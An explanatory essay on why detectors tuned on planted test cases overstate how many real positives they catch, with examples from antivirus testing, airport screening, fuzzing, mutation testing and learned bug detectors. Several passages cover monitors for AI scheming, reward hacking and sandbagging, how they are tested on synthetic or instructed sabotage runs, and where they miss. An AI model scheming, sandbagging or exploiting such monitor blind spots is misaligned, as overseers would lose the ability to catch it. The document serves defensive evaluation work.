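# When detectors are tuned to catch their own planted test cases

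## How planted test cases are used, and how tuning on them misleads

The EICAR test file is a string of 68 printable characters that most antivirus products flag as if it were a virus. It is harmless, and when run under DOS it prints a line identifying itself and stops. Antivirus researchers wrote it in the early 1990s. According to *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), a guide from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), they wanted something that a helpdesk operator could dictate over the telephone to a customer checking whether their antivirus program was working. Testing with a real virus would be more meaningful but too dangerous. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006), the web page that distributes the file, compares it to lighting a fire in the office dustbin to test the smoke detector.

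If a scanner flags the EICAR test file, it is installed and switched on, but we still don't know whether it would catch any real malware, because the rule for flagging the file can be extremely narrow. According to AMTSO, the rule only has to check that a file begins with the test file's 68 characters, is no longer than 128 bytes and otherwise contains only whitespace. A scanner with only that rule would catch every copy of the EICAR file but would be useless against viruses.

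Developers test many other kinds of detector in a similar way. Astronomers add simulated signals to telescope data, software engineers insert bugs into working programs, and both count how many the search finds. Most of them want to estimate how many real positives the detector will catch, not just confirm that it is on. The count of planted cases can mislead them, especially if they adjusted the detector until it caught those cases.

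### Why developers plant cases

The most common reason for planting test cases is that real positives are rare. An airport security officer may never see a bomb on the X-ray screen, so many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts a prerecorded image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) studied a European airport where about 2.9% of the images contained such an insertion. Current AI models also rarely scheme unprompted, meaning that they rarely pursue their own goals covertly while appearing to cooperate. To build monitors for scheming, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, had language models write or act out 2,000 records of AI agents at work,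 half of them scheming and half benign.

Sometimes real positives are plentiful but nobody has a list of them. Every large program contains bugs, but a tester who doesn't know where they are can't say what share a tool has found. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, note that public bug reports often lack the detail needed to tell whether a tool has rediscovered a reported bug. They add that a test on known bugs may favour tools that resemble the ones that found those bugs. Testers who plant bugs have a complete list of the planted ones and can count how many a tool finds.

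METR, a group that evaluates AI models, ran into both problems when checking its own monitors. It searched its archive of agent runs and confirmed 103 natural examples of reward hacking, in which the model got around a task's constraints instead of doing the task. It also looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and found none. METR therefore instructed models to sabotage tasks, refuse them or hold back, and collected 1,505 such runs.

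Waiting for natural cases can also be dangerous. This is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitoring of internal AI agents with synthetic attacks, as GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes.

### Terms

A *detector* is any classifier, grader, monitor or search pipeline that decides whether a case is a positive. At an airport, the detector is the officer and the X-ray machine together. A *planted case* is an artificial positive that someone adds to the data to see whether the detector finds it, and a *natural case* is a real positive that nobody constructed for the test. The *recovery rate* is the share of planted cases that the detector flags. *Sensitivity* is the share of natural cases that it flags, which computer scientists also call recall and astronomers call completeness. Papers often use these terms loosely, and many report "recall" on cases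 they planted themselves.

Neither share means much without the *false positive rate*, the share of negatives that the detector flags by mistake. A detector that flags everything has a perfect recovery rate. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a simulation of a large company's computer network in which simple matching rules found 73% of the planted attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, the same rules found none.

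Most detectors give each case a score, and their developers choose a threshold above which a case is flagged. *AUROC*, which does not depend on the threshold, is the chance that the detector scores a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. METR's best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a threshold that flagged 5% of benign runs, the best monitors caught between 80% and 90% of the positives, but that threshold would still produce 500 false alarms in 10,000 benign runs.

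A *generator* is the procedure, program, model or person that produces planted cases, and a *family* is the set of cases that come from one generator or one recipe. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), the starting material comes from earlier benchmarks, and a single language model, Gemma 4, wrote everything else. Cases in a family tend to share features. Some of these are *artefacts*, which result from how the cases were made and which natural cases mostly lack. The benchmark includes checks for artefacts, including whether effects that other researchers found with other generators also appear with Gemma 4.

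*Tuning* is any change to a detector in response to test results. It includes changes to thresholds, prompts, training data and rules, as well as choosing one model over another.

### The tune-and-retest loop

Tuning on planted cases usually goes like this:

1. The developers plant a set of cases among ordinary data.
2. They run the detector and count the planted cases it misses.
3. They read the misses and look for what went wrong.
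4. They adjust the detector, perhaps with a lower threshold, a new rule, a reworded prompt or extra training examples.
5. They run it again, on the same cases or on fresh ones from the same generator, and return to the misses until the rate satisfies them.
6. They report the rate from the last run.

Almost all of this tuning is good engineering, and a developer who never looked at the misses would be negligent. The problem is that the detection rate reported at the end is measured on cases already used to tune the detector, or on cases very similar to them.

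Storf and colleagues describe one version of the loop. Their detector was a language model with a written instruction, and the simplest instruction they started from asked only for a suspicion score between 1 and 10. In each round, with a language model's help, they studied the transcripts the detector had misjudged and looked at the reasoning of other detectors that had judged the same transcripts correctly. They turned the useful part of that reasoning into five variants of the instruction and kept the one that scored best on a validation set. They stopped after three rounds because each fix had begun to cause new errors elsewhere. They avoided the misleading last step of the loop by reporting results on 7,500 separate runs, in which agents had executed real code in other environments.

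Machine-learning developers conventionally fit a detector on a training set, choose between versions on a validation set, and leave a test set unused until they have finished. Developers who repeatedly tune a detector and retest it on the same planted cases are using one set for all three purposes. This is true even if no algorithm is trained on those cases. According to the blog mathbabe (2011), if a developer looks at the test results before settling on a model, the test set "is just another part of your training set".

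The blog post *Clever Methods of Overfitting* names two ways this happens. "Parameter tweak overfitting" means choosing a system's settings by their score on the test set. "Human-loop overfitting" means that a person is part of the learning process and nobody accounts for what that person has learned from the data. Suppose a monitor misses a transcript in which an AI agent copies customer records and calls it a backup. A developer reads the transcript and adds a line about unexplained backups to the monitor's prompt. The monitor now contains a fact about one planted case, just as if a training algorithm had put it there. A developer who never opens a case and only keeps whichever version scores highest still passes on some information, though less per round. The post's remedy is to keep test examples away from both the human and the algorithm.

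Commercial pressure can also lead vendors to tune their products to planted test cases. In the 1990s, some testers compared antivirus products using harmless files generated by Rosenthal's Virus Simulator. According to AMTSO, vendors then had to add detections for those files or lose marks. Spycar, a later set of harmless programs that imitated spyware, was designed to test whether a product recognised spyware-like behaviour. Vendors wrote signatures for the Spycar files themselves, so testers could no longer tell from a pass whether a product had recognised the behaviour or just the files.

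### Luck, family habits and the gap that was there already

A detector's reported recovery rate can exceed its sensitivity for three reasons, which need different remedies. Simple algebra can separate their effects into the terms of a sum.

One is luck with the particular planted cases. Any finite set happens to suit some versions of a detector better than others. If a developer tries five equally good prompts, the one that best suits the cases will score highest, and its score will overstate how good it is. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* reports that the effects of this kind of overfitting are often as large as the differences between the learning algorithms being compared. Larger sets help. Storf and colleagues found that the ranking of their candidate prompts stabilised at about 1,000 cases. At the airport, each officer needed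 to see roughly 100 projected images before 70% of the variation in hit rates between officers reflected real differences between them. A retest on fresh cases from the same generator removes this bias entirely, provided that the developer does it once and then stops tuning.

Testing on fresh cases from the same generator does not correct the second source of error, the detector's reliance on features those cases share. The clearest example comes from fuzzers, tools that look for bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. LAVA-M, a popular fuzzing benchmark, consists of four small programs into which a tool called LAVA automatically inserted bugs, more than 2,000 of them in one program alone. Each bug is triggered when some part of the input equals a particular constant. A fuzzer can therefore do very well by collecting the constants it finds in the program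 and trying them as inputs, and *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) notes that relatively simple techniques can find all of the LAVA-M bugs. Ten thousand more bugs from the same tool would give the same inflated result. Bundt and colleagues warn that this allows fuzzers to "optimize for the benchmark".

Exposing the problem takes test cases of a different type from those used in tuning. Canale tuned a set of detection rules when 16 types of simulated attack existed, then wrote ten more types. The tuned rules found 85% of the attacks of the older types and 22% of the newer ones. Some of that drop may have nothing to do with tuning, because Canale didn't divide the types at random and the later ten may be harder to catch. Even so, the 85% figure would have been a poor guide to how well the rules would catch new types of attack.

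A third source of error, present before any tuning, is that planted cases may be easier to find than natural ones, even for a detector whose developers have never seen them. LAVA can insert a bug only along a path that some known input already takes through the program, so its bugs are close to the code that fuzzers reach first. Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers for a total of more than 80 years of processor time on programs that contained both planted bugs and 50 documented real ones, and no fuzzer found any of the real ones.

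The same weakness is visible in X-ray images. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 airport officers to rate 600 projected images. By their ratings, 24% of such images contained artefacts, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle. In 26%, the scene made no sense, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Of the images of loose items in a tray, 65% had one fault or the other, compared with 8% of images of actual bags.

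Developers can remove artefacts once they know about them. The models that METR had instructed to sabotage tasks often mentioned in their reasoning that the user had told them to, which would have made detection trivial. METR had another model delete those remarks, and put the uninstructed runs through the same editing so that signs of editing wouldn't reveal which runs were positives. It still warns that many of the instructed examples are obvious. A detector can also miss planted cases but catch real ones. Rosenthal's simulator rests on the premise that a product able to detect a real virus should also detect an imitation of it. AMTSO rejects this because there is no reason for a good scanner to react to stray fragments of virus code.

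In practice, a single number often reflects both these errors and real improvement. Officers at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied learned at once whether they had caught a projected weapon, and European rules prescribe extra training for those whose hit rate falls too low. The average hit rate rose over four years, and it was based on almost 1.2 million projected images, so luck can't explain much of the rise. The officers may have become better at finding weapons, or they may have grown familiar with the images. The library held about 1,000 images per type of machine, and the airport replaced as little as a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

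Covert tests, in which people tried to carry real weapons and other prohibited items past the officers, provided a partial check. These items were also planted, but without the artefacts of projection. The officers found 79% of them, a lower rate than for the projected images. But an officer whose hit rate on projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. So the recovery rate overstated how much the officers would catch, but it was still useful for judging which officers were better at finding prohibited items.

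### What a failed test proves

A low recovery rate on planted cases is easier to interpret than a high one. Tuning and artefacts mostly raise the rate, so a detector that still misses easy planted cases is broken in some way. If a scanner that normally flags the EICAR test file doesn't flag it, someone should find out why the scanner isn't running, regardless of how well the file represents modern malware.

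Missing a planted case indicates a fault only if the case contains something the detector is supposed to react to. AMTSO notes that support for the EICAR file is customary but not compulsory, so a product that never supported the file isn't faulty for failing to detect it.

In Canale's simulation, planted attacks exposed a gap in the detectors. The attacks included 39 bulk thefts of data that left traces in only one log, such as an account reading an entire database table. Every pipeline that stayed within the limit on false alarms missed all 39, because none of the pipelines recorded how much data each account normally read from each table at each hour of the day. With such records added, and similar ones for copying between sites, the recommended pipeline found 29 of the 39 with no additional false alarms. Canale calls this a targeted fix, written after the gap was found. The original misses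 are good evidence that the gap was real, but the 29 detections come from retesting on the cases that prompted the fix. They don't show how well the pipeline would detect a thief who took the same data slowly.

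## What theory says about the gap between planted and natural cases

Suppose a developer tunes a detector on 200 planted cases and reports the share it catches at the end. Four rates matter here, and the developer normally sees only one of them. R₀ is the reported rate, on the 200 cases used in tuning. R₁ is the rate the detector would reach on an endless supply of fresh cases from the same generator. R₂ is the average rate it would reach across all the generators that a reasonable tester might have used instead. S is the sensitivity, the rate on natural cases. The gap between the reported rate and the sensitivity is then a sum of three terms:

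R₀ − S = (R₀ − R₁) + (R₁ − R₂) + (R₂ − S)

This follows from arithmetic, since R₁ and R₂ cancel, but it quantifies each of the three sources of error introduced earlier. R₀ − R₁ is the *sample term*, which is due to chance in which 200 cases were drawn. R₁ − R₂ is the *family term*, the detector's advantage on cases from one generator. R₂ − S is the *planted-versus-natural term*, the difference that remains after averaging over generators. Any of these terms can be negative.

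A fresh batch from the same generator estimates R₁, so it removes only the sample term.

R₂ is the vaguest of these rates because there is no agreed list of reasonable generators. Two testers with different lists would agree on the total gap but divide it differently between the family term and the planted-versus-natural term.

### Luck with the sample

Suppose a detector catches 70% of the cases its generator produces. Its score on 200 such cases has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032. Suppose the developer then tries 50 equally good versions whose scores vary independently. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score should be about 0.70 + 2.25 × 0.032 = 0.77, seven points above that version's true catch rate.

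The excess grows slowly with the number of versions and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. The expected best score is 0.80 with 500 versions, and 0.73 with 50 versions and 1,000 cases. Real versions of a detector are rarely independent, since most are small edits of one another and miss the same hard cases. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the expected best score falls from 0.77 to 0.75.

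This calculation applies to a developer who writes all 50 versions before scoring any. In the tune-and-retest loop, the developer writes each version after seeing how the last one did. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) compares the two situations. If an analyst fixes a list of m questions about a data source in advance, the number of cases needed to answer them all accurately grows only with the logarithm of m. If the analyst chooses questions based on earlier answers, and those answers are plain averages over the data, the number needed can grow in proportion to m, even with a single round of adaptation.

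A simulation by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, shows how large the effect can be. An analyst has 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label set by coin flip, so no classifier can be right more than half the time. The analyst keeps the attributes whose correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and passes a modest threshold in both, then lets the 500 with the strongest training correlations vote. The resulting classifier scores over 63% on the holdout set, even though the analyst used that set only to check each attribute and never fitted anything to it in the ordinary sense.

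Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. For each question, it compares the answer on the training set with the answer on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst gets the training answer and learns only that it held up. If they differ, the analyst gets the holdout answer with random noise added, and the correction uses up part of a fixed budget. The number of questions can then grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided the analyst doesn't overfit too often. In the coin-flip simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

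They also give a cruder argument, useful for judging how much a developer has learned from a test set. If all the feedback so far fits into k bits, it could have taken at most 2ᵏ forms, and the chance of a badly misleading score is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be for a detector fixed in advance. With 2,000 planted cases, a fixed detector's score has less than one chance in 10¹⁷ of being off by more than ten points. Ten pass-or-fail answers multiply this bound by about a thousand, which leaves it negligible. Ten scores to the nearest percentage point multiply it by about 10²⁰, so the argument no longer rules out a large error, though the scores may still be accurate.

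These guarantees apply only to the distribution that the holdout cases came from. If a generator produced those cases, even a perfectly protected holdout set gives an accurate estimate of only R₁.

### An artefact that a fresh batch cannot expose

Suppose a detector picks up the real signal in 60% of positives, whether planted or natural. The generator also leaves an artefact in 90% of its cases, perhaps a phrase that a language model overuses, and 5% of natural cases contain the same artefact. During tuning, the developer adds a rule that flags any case containing it. A training algorithm could also learn this rule without anyone noticing. Assume that the artefact and the signal occur independently. The detector now misses a positive only when it doesn't pick up the signal and the artefact is absent.

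The tuned detector misses 0.40 × 0.10 = 4% of planted cases, so the recovery rate rises from 60% to 96%. It misses 0.40 × 0.95 = 38% of natural cases, so sensitivity rises from 60% to 62%.

A careful developer will generate a fresh batch and test again. The detector also scores 96% on this batch, because 90% of the new cases carry the artefact too. The sample term is zero, but the 34-point gap remains. If ordinary negatives hardly ever contain the artefact, the false positive rate doesn't change either, so none of the developer's measurements reveals the problem.

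How those 34 points divide depends on how often other generators leave the artefact in their cases. If they leave it in 5% of cases, R₂ is 62%, the whole gap is a family term, and a test on a second generator would expose it. If every available generator leaves it in 90% of cases, perhaps because they are all language models that tend to use the same phrases, R₂ is 96% and switching generators reveals none of the gap. If the figure is 30%, R₂ is 72%, so the family term is 24 points and the planted-versus-natural term is 10. An estimate of R₂ depends more on how many generators the tester tried than on how many cases each one produced.

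### What the error does to a count of missed cases

Developers often want a recovery rate so they can estimate how many real positives they have missed. H. D. Mills proposed a formula for this in software engineering in 1972, and *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, traces the idea to the methods biologists use to count fish. A biologist can release marked fish into a lake, take a catch, and estimate the population from the share of the catch that is marked.

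A tester inserts t known bugs into a program. A debugger who doesn't know which ones they are then finds s bugs, c of them inserted. If inserted and original bugs are equally easy to find, c/s should be close to t/N, where N is the total number of bugs, including the inserted ones. So N is about st/c. In the Air Force report's example, a program has 80 original bugs and 20 inserted ones. The debugger finds 25 bugs, 6 of them inserted, so the estimated total is 83, of which 63 are original. If 5 of the 25 had been inserted bugs, the estimate would have been exactly right, so a difference of one inserted bug changes the estimate by 17.

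The same formula, rearranged, estimates the number of natural cases as the number found divided by the recovery rate. If the detector with the artefact rule has found 31 natural cases with no false alarms, a rate of 96% gives a total of 31 / 0.96 = 32.3, which implies that it missed about one. At the true rate of 62%, the total is 50, so it missed 19. The usual error bars would not reveal this error. If the 96% comes from 200 fresh planted cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 93% to 99%, which corresponds to between zero and two missed cases.

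The formula fails here because it assumes that planted and natural cases are equally easy to find, and they are not. The Air Force report acknowledges this assumption. It describes a general impression that any debugger would find some bugs quickly, while others are consistently hard to find. If so, the debugger is in practice sampling only the easier bugs, and the formula estimates how many of those there are.

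*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* suggests sorting bugs by difficulty and estimating each class separately. Its worked example has 1,200 easy bugs, 600 medium and 200 hard. With ideal data, the formula gives the correct totals for easy and medium bugs, but it can't estimate the hard ones because the second debugger finds none. The tester can keep both debuggers working until they find enough hard bugs or, to avoid that expense, complete the estimate from prior knowledge that a tenth of the program's bugs are hard. For rare events such as scheming by AI models, finding enough hard cases may take a very long time, and nobody knows what share of the total they make up.

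*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, calls the assumptions behind such estimates troubling and advises against putting much confidence in the estimates, but describes a prediction with known weaknesses as better than a guess. Using the prediction seems right when we know the direction of its error. If planted cases are easier to catch than natural ones, the formula tends to undercount the missed cases, so "about one missed" is better read as "probably at least one".

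### Bounding the loss on natural cases

Learning theorists study a general version of this problem, in which a classifier learns from one kind of data and then has to work on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove an upper limit on its error in the new setting. Call the data with planted cases the source and the data with natural cases the target. With probability at least 1 − δ, every detector h in a given class H satisfies

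εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½D + 4√[(2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- εₛ(h) and εₜ(h) are the shares of cases that h gets wrong in the source and in the target.
- D measures how different the two kinds of data look to detectors in H. Take any two detectors in the class and work out how often they disagree on source data and how often on target data. D is twice the largest difference between those frequencies that any pair produces, and the tester estimates it from unlabelled samples.
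- m is the number of unlabelled cases in each sample, and d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. The square-root term allows for sampling error in D.
- δ is the chance of a sample so unlucky that the bound fails.
- λ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single detector in H can achieve.

The λ term means that realistic inputs aren't enough. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that bringing the two samples closer together can fail to help when no single classifier does well on both. A generator might produce inputs that nobody could tell apart from natural ones and still mislead if it labels the wrong ones positive.

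The artefact example shows how loose the bound can be. On positives alone, every error is a miss, and λ is zero if the class includes a detector that flags everything. The class presumably also includes a rule that flags the artefact and a rule that flags nothing. Those two disagree on 90% of planted cases and 5% of natural ones, so ½D is at least 0.85. Even with unlimited samples, the bound can guarantee only that the miss rate on natural cases is below 0.04 + 0.85 = 0.89, which means a sensitivity of at least 11%. The true sensitivity is 62%. D depends on the worst pair of detectors in the class, regardless of how much the detector in question relies on the artefact.

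The bound is much looser at realistic sample sizes. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their theory with Amazon reviews, using classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601 and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product. With 5,000 reviews and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone is about 9.7, though an error rate can't exceed 1. Shrinking that term to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews of each type. They say they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers.

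More data wouldn't remove the other obstacles. Estimating λ requires labelled target cases, and a tester with enough of those could measure sensitivity directly. Ben-David and colleagues estimated D by training a classifier to tell two types of review apart, but this gives only a lower limit on D. The theorem needs an upper limit, which is intractable to compute even for linear classifiers. Rare positives are another obstacle. If one case in a thousand is positive, a detector that misses every positive and raises no false alarms has an error rate of 0.1%, so a bound on overall error implies nothing about sensitivity unless it is below 0.1%.

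The theory suggests a rough diagnostic. In the review data, the easier it was to tell two product types apart, the more accuracy a classifier trained on one lost when applied to the other. A tester with even a few dozen natural cases could similarly train a classifier to separate them from planted ones. If it succeeds on cases it hasn't seen, the generator is leaving detectable traces in the planted cases. A failure is less informative, because a better classifier might have succeeded.

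Close resemblance isn't always enough in practice, either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to notice planted errors in their own multiplication working. They modelled the planted errors on ones such models make. For one model, gemma-3, the generator exactly reproduced 99% of a sample of natural errors at least once in 10,000 attempts. After training, gemma-3 recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of those a version of itself had made unaided. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to context, since a model's own errors depend on the working before them, whereas the generator placed its errors at random.

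### The inverse crime

A generator and a detector can also share a mistaken assumption. Scientists face this risk in inverse problems, where they infer a hidden cause from measurements, such as an object's shape from the waves it reflects. They usually test their methods on synthetic data computed from a model of the physics. Colton and Kress, in a standard text on scattering, coined the term "inverse crime" for using the same model to produce and analyse the data. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) quotes their advice that the program producing the data should have "no connection to the inverse solver".

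A simplified version of Wirgin's algebra shows how the inverse crime can hide a model's error. Suppose an instrument reads p + ap² when the unknown quantity is p, but the analyst's model wrongly assumes that the reading equals p. With p = 0.4 and a = 0.5, the instrument reads 0.48, so the analyst's answer is 20% too high. If the analyst generates test data with the same wrong model, the synthetic reading is 0.4 and so is the answer. The method passes this test perfectly for any value of p, whatever the real physics.

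A monitor for AI agents runs a similar risk if it uses the same language model that wrote its planted transcripts. Misconduct the model doesn't associate with scheming will be missing from the planted cases, and the monitor will probably fail to flag it too, but these failures wouldn't lower the recovery rate because it counts only planted cases.

The standard precaution is to generate test data differently. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of electrical impedance tomography, which maps the inside of a body from electrical measurements at its surface, recommends simulating the data with an independent model of the physics. At a minimum, it says, the simulation should use a much finer mesh than the reconstruction, and the finer mesh shouldn't just be a subdivision of the coarser one. *AdjointFlow* (2026) applies the same principle to a neural network that reconstructs objects from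 scattered waves. Its training data came from an eighth-order numerical solver and its test data from fourth- and sixth-order solvers, which changed the simulated measurements by up to 10%. Such a test can catch a method that relies on one solver's quirks, but not an error in the equations that all the solvers approximate, so it addresses the family term but not the planted-versus-natural term.

In particular circumstances, some researchers defend the inverse crime, which is testing a method on data generated by the same model it uses for analysis. If a method fails this supposedly trivial test, more accurate data won't fix the problem. Wirgin gives the example of locating a mirror from a single reflected wave. Even with identical models, infinitely many positions fit the data, spaced half a wavelength apart. Measuring at two frequencies and keeping the position that fits both resolves the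 ambiguity.

*Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) gives a different defence for training and testing its networks on data from a single process. The study's purpose was to compare training objectives under equal conditions, and the researchers argue that a different process might lower all the scores without changing their order. The order did hold when they varied one of the simulation's filters.

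This is a fair defence when the quirks of the data help all competitors equally, but tuning tends to break that condition. Suppose a rival to the detector with the artefact rule ignores the artefact and picks up the real signal in 70% of all cases. Its sensitivity is higher, 70% against 62%, but it catches fewer of the planted cases, 70% against 96%, so a developer who keeps whichever version scores higher on planted cases will discard it.

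### The argument that simple faults are enough

The best-developed theoretical case for planted faults comes from mutation testing, which uses deliberately trivial ones. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "less than" turned into "less than or equal to". A test suite kills a mutant if some test gives a different result on it than on the original. The suite is the detector, and the share of mutants it kills is the recovery rate. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. Testers should leave these out of the count, though no algorithm can identify them in every case.

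*Fault-Based Testing* sets out two assumptions under which killing such mutants is evidence that tests will catch real bugs. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that a faulty program differs from a correct one only by small changes to its text. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, by Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, expresses this as a condition on the programmer, who must have understood the task well, so that a wrong program is still "close" to being right. The second, the coupling hypothesis, is that tests which catch all the simple faults in a program will also catch a high percentage of the complex ones. The reasoning is that a complex fault amounts to several simple faults at once, and a test that catches one of them alone will still catch the combination unless another fault masks its effect.

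In *The Theory of Composite Faults*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce calculate how likely one fault is to mask another. They consider a program with two steps, g followed by h, each containing a fault, and a test input that exposes the fault in g. The faulty g passes a wrong value to h, and masking occurs only if the faulty h turns that value into the output the correct program would have given. If h has n possible outputs, and every function of the right type is equally likely to replace it, the chance of this is 1/n. That is one half if h returns yes or no, and about one in four billion if it returns a 32-bit number. The assumption of equal likelihood is unrealistic, because programmers rarely replace a function with an unrelated one by accident, but Gopinath and colleagues argue that the result still holds when faulty versions must resemble the original text. In 25 real projects, they estimate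 that tests that caught faults separately kept more than 99% of that detection rate when the faults occurred together.

This reasoning applies only to faults that act separately. Two changes to the same operation can produce behaviour that neither would cause alone, and Gopinath and colleagues treat the result as a new fault outside the theory. They also distinguish two claims that are both called "coupling". The first is that tests that kill simple mutants also kill mutants with several changes. Earlier experiments support this, with kill rates of up to 99%. The second is that tests that catch simple faults also catch complex faults in general, which they say earlier research had not validated. The first claim compares planted faults with other planted faults, so it provides little evidence about the planted-versus-natural term.

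*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) states that mutants are worth killing only if they are coupled to real faults. It also reports that developers in its study used mutants to guide improvements to their code and tests, rather than only writing a minimal test for each one. Writing the smallest test that kills a given mutant is much like tuning a detector by adding a rule for one planted case. Developers who ask why no test covered that part of the program may also catch faults that nobody planted there.

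The competent programmer hypothesis is hard to apply to detectors of malware, theft or scheming. Small edits can imitate a programmer's mistakes because those mistakes leave the program close to correct. Attackers aren't trying to write the correct program, and they may deliberately choose methods unlike anything the detector has caught before.

Test suites have another advantage over many detectors because they can catch a fault only through its effects. A suite runs the program and checks its output without seeing the text of the mutation. An artefact can still make the fault too easy to reach, as the constants that trigger LAVA's bugs do for fuzzers. But a detector that reads code, transcripts or images can respond directly to signs of planting. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) reports that the recall of one code-reading detector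 fell by 56% when real bugs replaced planted ones.

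## Tests that score one detector on both planted and natural cases

The most direct way to measure the gap is to score one detector on both planted and natural cases. With fresh planted cases, the difference between the scores is roughly the family term plus the planted-versus-natural term, and this design can't separate the two. It also needs natural cases that somebody has already found, and these may be easier to find than the ones nobody has noticed yet.

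### A drop in recall and a collapse in precision

He and colleagues trained CuBERT, a language model pretrained on source code, to detect variable misuses, in which a programmer types the name of one variable but means another. The training data had equal numbers of correct functions and functions with a randomly planted misuse. The detector was close to perfect on a test set built the same way. They then replaced the planted bugs in the test set with real ones from the history of GitHub projects. Recall fell by 56 percentage points, and precision, the share of flagged functions that really are buggy, fell by 7. Finally, they added a large amount of correct code, because correct programs outnumber buggy ones by around 2,000 to 1 in practice, and precision fell to 3%.

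Only the first step compares planted bugs with natural ones. The effect of the second comes mostly from the ratio of correct to buggy functions. In the main experiments, a detector trained only on planted misuses found 119 of 336 real ones but also flagged about 3,350 of 61,539 correct functions, a false positive rate of 5.4%. At those rates, precision would be about 87% on a test set with equal numbers of buggy and correct functions, but it is only about 3% with 183 correct functions for every buggy one. A developer who tests on a balanced set of planted bugs will therefore overestimate precision on real code, even if the planted bugs are perfectly realistic.

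He and colleagues collected their real bugs by searching project histories for changes that matched the rewrite rules of an existing bug generator. A generator could in principle have planted these bugs, and they differed from the planted ones mainly in which variable the programmer confused and where. This makes the drop in recall more surprising, since recall fell by more than half on a test with no new type of bug. It would presumably have fallen further if the test had included types of bug outside the rules.

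BugLab trains a generator alongside the detector to learn which bugs to plant. For one type of neural network, training on BugLab's misuses instead of random ones raised recall on real misuses from 36% to 51%, but precision stayed at about 1%.

To fix this, He and colleagues add a second phase of training. The detector first learns from about 150,000 planted bugs and as many correct functions. It then trains on a few hundred real bugs (626 for variable misuse, 872 for wrong operators such as "<" in place of "<=") mixed with a realistic amount of correct code. To check whether the real bugs or the amount of correct code mattered, they also ran the second phase with the same amount of correct code but planted bugs instead of real ones. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report on real bugs kept out of training.

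| Training | Variable misuses found, of 336 | False alarms | Wrong operators found, of 491 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 119 | about 3,350 | 241 | about 2,250 |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | 127 | 139 |
| Planted, then planted among much correct code | 21 | 38 | 29 | 79 |
| Planted, then real among much correct code | 46 | 25 | 216 | 197 |

The last two rows differ only in where the second batch of bugs came from. Using real bugs in that batch raised the number of wrong operators found from 29 to 216. For variable misuse, it more than doubled the number found and reduced false alarms. The planted bugs were still useful, since a detector trained only on real misuses flagged nothing.

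For variable misuse, though, the remedy raised precision from 3% to 65% but reduced the number of misuses found from 119 to 46. The two-phase detector missed 86% of the real misuses in the test. Its higher precision isn't only due to a stricter threshold, since its average precision across all thresholds was three to four times that of the detector trained on planted bugs alone.

He and colleagues then ran the detector on over a thousand projects they hadn't used for training and checked 100 of its variable-misuse warnings by hand. Fifty were bugs and another ten were lesser faults, such as unused variables. With both counted, precision was 60%. The test on real bugs had given 65%, so it predicted performance in use fairly well.

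The warnings about wrong operators showed that natural cases, like planted ones, can contain patterns that don't indicate bugs. Of 100 warnings checked, only six were bugs, and 80 were matters of coding convention, such as comparing a value with Python's None using "==" instead of "is". The detector had learned to flag these because programmers had changed them in the code histories that supplied the real bugs.

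### Why covering the natural errors wasn't enough

An obvious response to these results is to build a generator that produces every error that occurs naturally. Wu and colleagues came close to this for multiplication, in a study of small models solving arithmetic problems and Sudoku puzzles. The models worked step by step and learned to announce a mistake whenever the previous step was wrong. One of them, gemma-3, still missed most of its natural errors in multiplication.

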